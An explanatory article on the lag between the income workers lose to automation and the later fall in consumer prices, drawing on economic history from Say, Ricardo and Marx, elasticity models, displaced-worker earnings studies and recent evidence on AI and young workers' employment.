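# Automation, wages and consumer prices: the gap between lost pay and cheaper goods

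## What the lag between lost pay and lower prices is

The lag is the time between the fall in labour income that automation causes and the fall in the cost of living that the same automation brings. Automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do, can cut a household's pay. It can also cut the price of what the household buys, since a firm that needs less labour to make something can sell it for less. An employer can end a job in a day, while the saving may take years to reach shop prices, may reach them only in part, or may lower the prices of goods that the dismissed worker seldom buys. Some households may go through real hardship in the meantime, even if the technology makes almost everyone richer in the end.

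Economists have no settled name for the lag between lost pay and lower prices. Labour economists study what happens to people who lose their jobs, macroeconomists study how costs affect prices, and economic historians debate Engels' pause, the decades of early British industrialisation when output per worker rose much faster than real wages.

Artificial intelligence has made the subject current. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that the prices of many goods would eventually fall dramatically, while land and luxury goods might become more expensive. In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). So far, neither lost pay nor lower prices from AI are large in the data. *Artificial Intelligence and the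 U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that the effects on jobs are small and somewhat mixed. It also finds that building data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to lift headline inflation.

### Income, prices and two kinds of real wage

Labour income is pay per hour times hours worked, so it can fall through a lower wage, a shorter week or the loss of the job. Displacement here means the loss of a job, or of the tasks that made up a job, to a machine or program. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for people who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position. None of these reasons is specific to automation, so the bureau's counts can be used to study how displaced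 workers fare in general, but not to work out how many were replaced by machines.

A price index compares the cost of a basket of goods and services with its cost at a starting date. If the basket cost 100 at the start and costs 97 now, the same shopping costs 3 per cent less. The US consumer price index was about 337 in October 2026, on a scale where prices in the early 1980s equal 100.

A real wage is a wage divided by a price. CORE Econ's *The supply side of the macroeconomy* defines it as the wage in terms of the goods and services it can buy, but its value depends on the choice of prices. *Three Wages and Two Prices* (Pencavel, 2025) distinguishes two versions. The consumption wage is the wage divided by the price of what workers buy, and it determines how well they live. The product wage is the wage divided by the price of what workers make, and it is closer to what an employer considers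 when deciding how many people to hire.

Automation can make a worker's product wage rise faster than her consumption wage. Suppose the price of cloth falls by 20 per cent while a weaver's wage stays the same. Her product wage has risen by 25 per cent, because her employer must now sell a quarter more cloth to cover her pay. Unless her output per hour has risen by about as much, she has become more expensive to employ. If cloth is a twentieth of her spending, her consumption wage has risen by only about 1 per cent. Pencavel finds a smaller gap in American data for 1948 to 2019. The consumption wage grew more slowly than the product wage because consumer prices rose more than the prices of what American firms produced, partly because the consumer index includes imports and sales taxes. Employers cut back on labour more in response to a rise in the product wage than to a rise in the consumption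 wage.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that ends up in lower prices. If automation takes $10 off the cost of making a $50 item and the price drops to $45, pass-through is one half, and the firm keeps the other $5 for its owners or remaining staff. For a household that spends a fifth of its budget on that item, the 10 per cent price cut makes the whole basket 2 per cent cheaper. A cheaper input may barely change the price of the basket if it is a small part of production costs. Altman estimated that the price of a token, the fragment of text by which AI companies bill, fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, but this barely affected grocery prices because AI was a tiny part of what groceries cost to produce. Pass-through also varies. Lenzu, an economist at New York University, argues that AI may change it by altering how firms set prices and respond to their rivals.

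### Falling prices, slower inflation and rising real pay

Claims that automation will make life cheaper run together three different events.

Prices can fall in dollar terms. This is unusual for the whole basket, though it does happen for a month at a time. In June 2026, consumer prices fell by 0.4 per cent and average hourly pay rose by 0.3 per cent, so real hourly pay rose by 0.8 per cent after rounding, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026).

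Prices can also keep rising but more slowly, which economists call disinflation. Many forecasts about AI predict this. In *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*, Pringle (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Jeremy Siegel of the Wharton School expects personal AI agents to be a "disinflationary" force because they will shop and haggle for their owners. Shoppers may still pay more every year. In *The Economics of Feeling Ripped Off*, the economist Wolfers (2026) warns against wishing for falling prices because he thinks forcing the general price level down would almost certainly cause a recession.

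Pay can rise faster than prices whether prices are rising or falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that pay rose 3.5 per cent and prices 2.7 per cent over the year to November 2025, so the average hour of work bought 0.8 per cent more. Over the year to September 2026, the bureau found that pay rose 3.2 per cent and prices 3.7 per cent, so the average hour bought 0.5 per cent less.

The lag concerns the ratio of income to prices, compared with what both would have been without automation. If inflation would have been 3 per cent and automation holds it to 2, a basket of goods is about 1 per cent cheaper than it would have been, even though shoppers still see prices rise. Researchers cannot observe what prices would have been without automation and have to estimate them, which is one reason they disagree about how much consumers have saved.

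Official real-wage figures are also a poor guide to how the people most affected are doing. The bureau calculates average hourly earnings by dividing payroll by paid hours, so the average leaves out people without jobs and rises when employers lay off below-average earners. Hourly figures also miss changes in the length of the working week. In October 2026 real hourly pay for production and nonsupervisory workers rose by 0.1 per cent, but their real weekly pay fell by 0.3 per cent because they worked fewer hours. Real-wage figures also depend on the price index used. Over the year to September, prices rose 3.7 per cent on the index for all urban consumers and 3.9 per cent on the one for urban wage earners and clerical workers.

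### One household and its neighbour

Suppose a household's only earner makes 100 a year, and the basket of goods she buys each year also costs 100. Automation ends her job, while her neighbor keeps one that pays 100. She finds worse-paid work, earning 60 in the first year and 5 more each year after that. The basket still costs 100 in years 1 and 2, then gets 3 points cheaper each year as the savings from automation begin to lower prices. Her purchasing power is her income divided by the cost of the basket, times 100.

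| Year | Her income | Cost of basket | Her purchasing power | Hers, if the basket had cost 85 from year 1 | Neighbour's purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 71 | 100 |
| 2 | 65 | 100 | 65 | 76 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 97 | 72 | 82 | 103 |
| 4 | 75 | 94 | 80 | 88 | 106 |
| 5 | 80 | 91 | 88 | 94 | 110 |
| 6 | 85 | 88 | 97 | 100 | 114 |
| 7 | 90 | 85 | 106 | 106 | 118 |

She passes her old standard of living in year 7. Her shortfalls before then add up to 40 + 35 + 27.8 + 20.2 + 12.1 + 3.4, or about 139, which is 1.4 years of her old income. If the basket then stayed at 85 and her pay stopped rising at 100, her extra purchasing power would make up for that loss by year 15, leaving aside interest on any debts she ran up.

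If the whole price cut had come at once, with the basket at 85 from the first year, her shortfall would have been about 88. The delay in the price cut therefore accounts for roughly 50 of the 139, and the loss of the job accounts for the rest. For lower prices alone to make up for her lost pay in year 1, the basket would have had to cost 60, a cut of 40 per cent.

How fast her pay recovers affects the shortfall about as much as the whole lag does. If her income had risen by 10 a year instead of 5, and prices had fallen just as late, the shortfall would have been about 92.

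The neighbour never loses purchasing power and gains from the first price cut onward. The neighbour also gains more from each cut, because they have more to spend. The fall in prices from 100 to 85 adds about 18 to the purchasing power of a person earning 100 and about 11 to that of a person earning 60. Averages can therefore be misleading. If one household in ten were like hers and nine like the neighbour's, average purchasing power would be back at 100 in year 3, four years before hers passed that mark.

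All of this can happen without prices visibly falling. If general inflation added 3 per cent a year to every wage and price in the example, the purchasing-power columns would not change. The basket's sticker price would stay between about 101 and 103 from year 2 onward, and people would say that prices had been flat.

The example leaves out savings, unemployment benefit, a partner's pay and the chance to switch to goods that have become cheaper, all of which would make the loss easier to bear. Her pay also recovers steadily in the example, but not everyone's does.

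### The hardship argument

The case that the lag causes a period of hardship rests on four premises, and the sections that follow test them.

1. Displaced workers lose income quickly.
2. Cost savings reach consumer prices late.
3. The goods that get cheaper are a small part of what these workers buy.
4. New work, and spending elsewhere in the economy, do not fill the gap in time.

The bureau's survey of displaced workers gives a first idea of the scale of lost income. About 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, and 66.1 per cent of them were working again in January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49 per cent were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier. Many displaced workers therefore find new jobs without losing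 pay, and the argument concerns those who do not.

Some theory supports the claim that savings arrive late. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, model an economy with sticky prices, which firms change only now and then, so they trail costs. When AI makes workers more productive, only part of the cost saving reaches buyers at first, so sales grow too little to keep everyone employed, and unemployment follows unless the central bank steps in. When AI replaces workers outright, prices in the industry that adopts it can even rise in the model, because firms all bid for the same machines at once. That result depends on a fixed stock of capital, which is a reasonable assumption for a few quarters but not for a decade. David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, thought in April 2026 that most companies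 had probably not yet made large savings from the newest AI models, let alone passed them on (Axios, *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*, 2026).

Arithmetic partly supports the premise about the basket. If the goods that automation makes cheaper are a fifth of a household's spending, a 30 per cent fall in their prices cuts the cost of the basket by 6 per cent. To bring the basket down to 85, as in the example, their prices would have to fall by 75 per cent while other prices stayed the same. Altman's forecast makes an exception for land, which points to the difficulty for anyone who pays rent.

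Economists disagree most over the premise about new work. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations. Depending on how fast AI advances, the results range from a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the unemployment rate to nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed by 2030. Retraining helps less if everybody does it at once. In the model of *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a faster inflow of retrained workers at first lowers the wage in the sector they move into. Laid-off workers also spend less, which reduces other firms' sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), falling wages do not correct this problem, because each firm still bears only a fraction of the lost spending that its own layoffs cause.

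The premises about income and new work determine whether there is any hardship, while those about prices mostly affect its size. If the savings had lowered shop prices at once, the worker in the example would have faced less hardship but would still have been short by 88. If she had found work at her old pay after one year, her loss would have stopped at 40, however late the price cuts came.

The argument also does not depend on pessimism about where automation leads. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* predicts large gains for workers overall but allows for real hardship for some of them on the way. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects AI to behave at first like earlier waves of automation, with new work appearing as old work disappears, and to cause far deeper displacement some years later. On that view, the lag could look harmless for some time before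 it became serious. The most confident reply to the hardship argument is the theory of compensation, which is much older than AI and holds that the lower prices themselves create the demand that puts displaced people back to work.

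## The argument that lower prices make up for lost jobs

The theory of compensation assumes that competition forces firms to cut their prices when a machine cuts their costs. Customers then buy more of the good or spend the savings on other things, and either way some employer has to hire people to meet the new demand.

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, illustrated this argument with the printing press. By his reckoning, one printer did the work of two hundred copyists, so 199 copyists in every 200 lost their jobs. But books became cheap and easier to read, and sales grew. Say guessed that the book trade, including paper-makers, type-founders and booksellers, came to employ a hundred times as many people as before. Sales had to grow enormously for that to happen, since a two-hundredfold rise in copies would only have employed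 as many printers as there had once been copyists.

Say acknowledged that machines harm the workers they replace. When a city lays water pipes, he wrote, the water-carriers' income passes to the mechanics and investors who provide the pipes. He thought the harm would be mild because slow adoption gives workers time to prepare, building the machines takes labour, and the carriers also buy the cheaper water. He expected competition to lower the price by the whole saving, but only after the inventor had enjoyed the advantage "for some years", so even in his account workers wait for cheaper goods until rivals copy the machine.

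In an 1821 article, the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch argued that growth in sales from lower prices would put displaced workers back in work, according to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019). David Ricardo, then the most prominent economist in Britain, abandoned the argument the same year.

### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, described a view he had previously held. If the same workers could make four times as many stockings and buyers wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the owner of the capital that had paid them would use it to employ people making something else. As late as 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that events changed his mind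 more than arguments did. In 1817 he had rejected reasoning from the writer John Barton similar to what he later accepted, and he then sat in Parliament while handloom weavers protested at their collapsing pay.

His new chapter, "On Machinery", rests on a numerical example. A capitalist who farms and makes necessaries has £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and necessaries that supports his workers for a year. They produce £15,000 worth of these goods, which replaces the stock and leaves him £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent. One year he sets half the workers to build a machine.

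| | Wages paid | Food and necessaries made | Machine made | Owner's profit, which he consumes | Left for next year's wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | £13,000 | £15,000 | none | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| Year of building | £13,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |
| Each later year | £5,500 | £7,500 | none | £2,000 | £5,500 |

When the machine is finished at the end of the year, the capitalist in Ricardo's example still has £20,000, made up of £7,000 of buildings and tools, the £7,500 machine and £5,500 of necessaries. He now needs only £7,500 of output a year to pay his reduced staff and keep his £2,000 profit. Since his profit is unchanged, he has no reason to regret the machine, but the fund that pays wages has fallen by 58 per cent. Ricardo had assumed that whatever raised owners' income would also raise total output, and he now saw that the two could move in opposite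 directions. He concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harm them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

In this account, lower prices help by letting the owner live as well as before on less than £2,000 and put the rest into wages. Ricardo expected such savings to "soon" exceed the original loss, but he did not say how soon. If the owner saved £1,000 a year and spent it all on wages, the fund would take seven and a half years to return to £13,000, ignoring any profit on the savings.

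The example assumes that the machine is invented suddenly and that its owner pays for it out of the wage fund. Ricardo said that inventions come gradually and are mostly paid for out of new savings, and he opposed discouraging machinery because that would send capital abroad. McCulloch thought the case possible but very unlikely. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), limited the danger to cases where people build machines when they would otherwise have made goods for workers, or where the machine uses up more of what workers consume than it produces. Ricardo's example of a machine that consumes workers' food was the farm horse. A farmer may find it profitable to feed horses with the food that used to support fifty of his hundred men.

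### Marx and the missing customers

Karl Marx, in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital* (1867), attacked the claim that a machine frees enough capital to employ the people it replaces. In his example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 men at £30 a year, then dismisses 50 and spends their £1,500 of wages on machinery. That capital is now tied up in the machinery, so none of it is free to hire anyone. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could have employed about 16 of the 50 at most.

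The dismissed men also no longer spend £1,500 a year on food and other necessities. Unless other buyers replace that spending, the people who produce those goods lose work and pay too. Marx granted that some displaced workers might eventually find jobs, but he thought their narrow training would confine them to overcrowded, badly paid trades, while each year's new recruits took the better vacancies.

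Marx's example leaves out the growth in output that Say and McCulloch expected from lower prices. He keeps spending on raw material fixed at £3,000, so the factory makes no more carpets than before, however cheap they become. A few pages later he accepts that machines usually produce far more than hand workers did, and that four times as much cloth needs four times as much cotton, which employs more people in growing it. He denies that this has anything to do with compensation, because the new jobs go to other people in other places. That difference hardly matters for the economy as a whole, but it matters most to the displaced workers.

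### Other ways back to work

In *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, Marco Vivarelli (2011) grouped the arguments from two centuries of this debate into six ways technology can restore the jobs it removes. Critics have disputed each of them.

| Route | How it creates jobs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | Someone has to build them | A machine pays only if building it takes less labour than it saves |
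| Lower prices | Buyers want more | Dismissed workers buy less, and firms with few rivals may keep the saving |
| New investment | Firms invest the extra profit they earn before prices fall | They may wait, or invest in more machines |
| Lower wages | Hiring becomes cheaper | Lower pay means less spending |
| Higher incomes | Workers get a share of the saving and spend it | This relied on a pattern of wage-setting that has weakened since the 1960s |
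| New products | New industries hire | New goods push out old ones, and some need few workers |

Investment matters most during the lag before prices fall. Until then, the firm keeps the saving from automation as profit, and it creates jobs if it spends that profit on expansion. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2026), in *New Technologies and Employment*, object that nothing obliges firms to reinvest promptly. They also argue that a delay can cause lasting unemployment even if every displaced worker is eventually rehired, because new machines keep displacing workers. For example, if automation displaced 1 per cent of workers every year and each took two years to find another job, about 2 per cent would be out of work at any time.

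Vivarelli found that lower prices did more than any other mechanism to limit job losses in Italy and the United States from 1960 to 1988. The offsetting forces fell short in Italy, while technology and employment rose together overall in the United States. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz also report two studies of larger groups of countries. Feldmann found that innovation raised unemployment only temporarily in 21 industrial countries. Autor and Salomons found that in 19 countries, rising productivity cut jobs in the industry where it occurred, but growth among that industry's customers and extra demand from lower prices made up the loss. Researchers have to measure technology indirectly in such studies, by patents or productivity, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The findings still suggest that compensation is real and that it often happens somewhere other than where the jobs disappeared.

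### When an industry gains jobs from automation

Whether the industry that automates ends up with more workers or fewer depends on how far its price falls and how strongly buyers respond. Let output per worker rise by g per cent. The industry then needs about g per cent fewer workers for the same output. Let the price fall by φg per cent, where φ (phi) is the fall in price for each 1 per cent rise in output per worker. Let ε (epsilon) be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. Buyers then take φεg per cent more, and the change in employment is the extra sales minus the labour saved:

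change in employment ≈ φεg − g = (φε − 1)g

James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) derives the case where φ equals 1, in which jobs grow whenever ε is above 1. When φ is lower, demand has to be more elastic, with ε above 1/φ. The table gives the percentage change in jobs when output per worker rises by 10 per cent.

| | Price has not moved (φ = 0) | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
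| ε = 0.5 | −10 | −7.5 | −5 |
| ε = 1.5 | −10 | −2.5 | +5 |
| ε = 3 | −10 | +5 | +20 |

In practice φ is usually below 1. Labour is only part of the cost of most goods, so a 10 per cent saving on labour doesn't reduce what firms pay for materials and rent, and the new equipment adds to their costs. Firms may also keep some of the saving. If wages are 60 per cent of costs and firms pass on 80 per cent of what they save, φ is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and the industry loses jobs unless ε is above about 2.1.

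The lag therefore reduces employment as well as purchasing power. When the machines start, φ is zero and the industry needs 10 per cent fewer workers, whatever its elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment recovers only when φ reaches two-thirds. An industry that will eventually employ 5 per cent more people can therefore spend years employing fewer, unless its firms keep staff on because they expect sales to rise. If elasticity is below 1, faster price cuts reduce the job losses but do not eliminate them.

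The formula covers only one industry, so it leaves out jobs gained at suppliers. If a lower price raises sales by 7.5 per cent, suppliers of materials also sell about 7.5 per cent more, and their hiring makes up for some of the lost jobs. Evidence from single firms, by contrast, can understate job losses, because a firm that automates, cuts its price and takes customers from its rivals may hire more people while the industry as a whole employs fewer.

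### Cotton, steel and cars

In Bessen's histories of three American industries, demand at first grew faster than output per worker, then more slowly. Over the nineteenth century, hourly output per cotton worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed far more workers. Makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while employment in steel mills fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

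His explanation is that demand became saturated. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, they start buying it for many other uses, such as curtains. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, further price cuts hardly increase sales. The table shows his rough estimates of elasticity and what the formula implies for jobs.

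| Industry | Early elasticity | φ needed for jobs to grow | Late elasticity | Change in jobs from a 10 per cent productivity gain, late, with φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.47 | 0.02 (1995) | −9.8 per cent |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.29 | 0.16 (1982) | −8.4 per cent |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 | 0.15 (2007) | −8.5 per cent |

In the early years of these industries, even a small fall in price created jobs, so a long delay before prices fell would have done little lasting damage to employment. A delay would also make little difference in a saturated industry now. It matters most in industries between these two stages, where the price elasticity of demand is a little above 1 and the effect on jobs depends on how much of the saving reaches buyers.

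The speed of automation does not explain the reversal. In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, Bessen points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. However, his estimates come from a simple demand curve fitted to long data series for three industries, and they assume that prices fell in step with productivity. His longer 2017 draft, *Automation and Jobs*, also tests the idea on computers. Between 1984 and 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing, where he expected demand to be less elastic, and with a weak increase in jobs elsewhere.

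### The present-day case for optimism

Modern optimists rely less on demand for the automated product than on demand for the work around it that people still do. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers gives the example of corn. Machines have cut its price at the farm to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, mostly because people still have to process, transport and sell the corn. As the automated steps become cheap, spending shifts to the steps that still need people, and their pay rises. On this argument, workers should hope that AI will be far better than they are at the tasks it takes over, because only then will its output become very cheap. The commentary notes that farming once employed 80 to 90 per cent of American workers and now employs less than 2 per cent, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold.

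Even if corn became free, a bag of chips would be only 2.5 per cent cheaper. The human work that keeps wages up also limits the price cuts that are supposed to create demand.

Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that higher productivity must raise demand for labour. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add, which can fall even as output per worker rises. An automated warehouse with two attendants has very high output per worker but little use for a third attendant. Acemoglu and Johnson think that automation raises wages when it comes with new tasks for people, or when industries that complement it hire enough, and that workers also need bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

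Supporters of this argument acknowledge substantial exceptions. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker replaces the worker but barely lowers the price. If a program costs 95 to do what an employee did for 100, the employee loses all her pay and buyers save at most 5. AI Frontiers acknowledges this case, and also that rapid job losses can overwhelm workers who would have coped with gradual ones.

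The argument fails completely if machines can do everything, because once a machine does a whole job, higher sales no longer create work for people in it. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. In the others, machines took over some of the tasks and left people the rest. He expected partial automation to remain the rule for ten or twenty years, but he made that forecast in the late 2010s, when AI could do far fewer tasks than it can now.

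## How quickly displaced workers lose income

Employers can need fewer workers even when machines take over only part of a job, and the hardship argument assumes that the workers they no longer need lose income quickly. This is true of people laid off after years with one employer, whose earnings typically fall by a quarter or more within a year. Part of that loss lasts for a decade or longer. The assumption is less clearly true of AI so far, because American employers seem to have responded mostly by hiring fewer young people, which doesn't reduce anyone's current pay.

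### Four ways to lose pay

Automation can reduce labour income through layoffs, fewer new hires, shorter hours, or pay that slowly falls behind prices. Suppose new software lets a firm of 100 people manage with 10 per cent less labour, and 2 per cent of its staff leave voluntarily each month. The table lists the firm's options, ordered from the largest to the smallest immediate loss of income for a single worker.

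| Route | Who loses | What each of them loses at first | Time to cut the real wage bill by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 10 employees | All their pay, until they find other work | None |
| Not replacing people who leave | About 10 people the firm would have hired | The pay of the job they did not get, minus what they earn elsewhere | Just over 5 months |
| Shorter hours | All 100 | 10 per cent | None, if contracts allow it |
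| Freezing pay while prices rise 3 per cent a year | All 100 | About 3 per cent in the first year | About 3½ years |

This firm can lose a tenth of its staff without dismissing anyone, but losing a third that way would take about 20 months. Firms are therefore more likely to lay people off when a technology suddenly saves a lot of labour.

### Why jobs go before wages

The firm would save the same amount by cutting everyone's pay by 10 per cent, but employers rarely do this. A pay cut angers staff, and the best of them can leave, while a layoff removes the people it hurts. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) gives two reasons why firms pay experienced staff more than they could earn elsewhere, and both also discourage pay cuts. Some firms find that higher pay makes people work better. Others offer modest pay at the start of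 a career and promise good pay later, and a pay cut would break that promise.

The economists Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski surveyed Americans claiming unemployment benefit and found that most would have accepted a pay cut of 5 to 10 per cent to keep their jobs, but employers hardly ever discussed it with them. With automation, a cut that small often wouldn't have saved the job. An employee paid 100 would have to give up 80 per cent of her pay to compete with a program that does the same work for 20, but only 5 per cent if the program costs 95.

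When employers cut jobs first, the lag between lost pay and cheaper goods is much harder to bear because the loss falls on fewer people. A 10 per cent fall in the price of a basket of goods fully makes up for a 10 per cent pay cut, but it does very little for somebody with no pay.

### What a layoff costs

Jacobson and colleagues matched Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 with the number of people each firm employed. They studied workers born between 1930 and 1959 who had at least six years with one employer by 1980. Between 1980 and 1986, 6,435 of them left firms whose workforce had shrunk by 30 per cent or more. The records don't show why workers left, so the researchers used this cut-off to exclude most people who had quit or been fired for poor work. They compared this group with workers who kept their jobs throughout.

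Workers who left at the end of 1981 earned about $2,100 less in 1986 than they had in the late 1970s, in 1987 prices. Those who had kept their jobs earned about $3,100 more. The layoffs therefore cost the workers who left about $5,200 a year, more than twice the drop in their own pay.

Across the whole sample, losses averaged about 40 per cent of 1979 earnings in the first year and 27 per cent in the fifth. There was little sign of recovery after the third year.

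| Group | Loss in first year, per cent | Loss in fifth year, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Men | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| Women | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| Steel and other primary metals | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Finance, insurance and property | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Pittsburgh, 1982 (weak labour market) | 49.8 | 33.9 |
| Philadelphia, 1985 (strong labour market) | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Factory workers who found a job in the same industry | 27.5 | 16.5 |
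| Factory workers who left manufacturing | 51.5 | 37.8 |

Time out of work explains at most a quarter of what these workers would lose by retirement. The rest comes from lower earnings in later jobs. Even factory workers who stayed in their old industry were earning a sixth less in the fifth year, which suggests that part of their old pay depended on their employer. They may have had skills that only that firm needed, or a pay rate that its union had won. Losses in finance may have been small because skills there transfer more easily, or because the industry was hiring.

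Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff. In their last quarter before leaving, they earned about $1,000 less than expected, and temporary layoffs account for about half of the shortfall. A worker may therefore lose hours before losing the job. People who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also lost pay, about a fifth as much as those who left.

The size of these losses depends on the study's design. Jacobson and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the people who left, because they never again had earnings in Pennsylvania. Some had probably moved away, while others may never have worked again. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the losses by about 15 percentage points. However, the comparison workers had unusually steady careers, with one employer for more than a decade, so the losses look larger than they would beside an average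 worker's. Employers might also lay off people whose pay was going to stagnate anyway. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) accounted for this by allowing each worker a separate earnings trend, and the estimated losses rose slightly.

National data show the same pattern as Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, which was a bad place to lose a job. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records for 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, the men lost 39 per cent of their previous earnings if the layoff came in a recession and 25 per cent if it came in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, their losses were still 15 to 20 per cent after a recession layoff and about 10 per cent otherwise.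 Over 20 years, with later losses discounted by 5 per cent a year, the men lost a total of 1.4 years of earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

The worker in the household example lost 40 per cent of her income in the first year, about the Pennsylvania average, but was back at her old pay by year 9. That recovery was optimistic compared with the findings of both studies.

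These losses look worse than those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, where about half of people who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before. Davis and von Wachter explain that such surveys have no comparison group, leave out earnings lost while people are out of work, and rely on respondents' memories. Their own figures cover an unlucky minority. American employers made about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011, and many of these, perhaps most, caused little hardship.

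Neither study isolates the effect of automation. Pennsylvania's steelworkers lost their jobs to recession and foreign competition as well as to machines. Both studies estimate how much income workers lose after a mass layoff, whatever its cause. Automation could make those losses larger if it also reduces demand for the same skills at other firms. Factory workers who had to leave manufacturing lost more than twice as much in the fifth year after being laid off as those who found work in their old industry.

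### Layoffs bunch in recessions

The rate of job loss varies widely over time. In Davis and von Wachter's data, the share of men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9 per cent in 1980 to 5.0 per cent in 1983.

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued that job losses from automation are also concentrated in recessions. They found that essentially all of the long fall in routine employment in the United States happened in downturns. Routine jobs are those that follow set rules, such as assembly work and bookkeeping. These jobs did not come back afterwards, which in their view explains why total employment has recovered so slowly from recessions since 1990. Firms have a reason to reorganise in a recession, because they lose little by stopping work to install machines when they have few orders.

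*The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2015) sorts American occupations into two groups by how their employment moved between 1976 and 2013. The groups roughly correspond to routine and non-routine work. Employment patterns in both groups changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly faster from the three recessions that followed.

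Critics accept that routine jobs disappear in recessions but doubt that technology is the reason. Foote and Ryan (2014), in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, point out that middle-skill jobs have always risen and fallen more than others, partly because so many of them are in volatile industries. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is modern technology responsible for jobless recoveries?*, looked for the pattern in 71 recessions across 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after the recent recessions, but employment did not, and industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did no worse than before. In a summary for the LSE, they report that the United States was an exception, with routine-heavy industries recovering more slowly in recent years. Jaimovich and Siu's finding may therefore reflect something particular to America, such as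 its employers or its labour laws, rather than a general effect of automation.

Either way, the timing hurts workers, because more of them lose their jobs in downturns, when a layoff costs them the most income. The dispute matters more for interpreting current data. If Jaimovich and Siu are right, several years with few job cuts are weak evidence that a technology will displace few people, since employers may delay the cuts until the next downturn.

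### AI and young workers

The most closely watched evidence on AI comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment was falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The economists ranked occupations by estimates of how many of their tasks a language model could take on, then split them into five groups.

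Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

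The decline came from reduced hiring. Young workers who already had jobs in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and other occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. The pattern resembles the second row of the table of routes, and there is little sign so far of the others.

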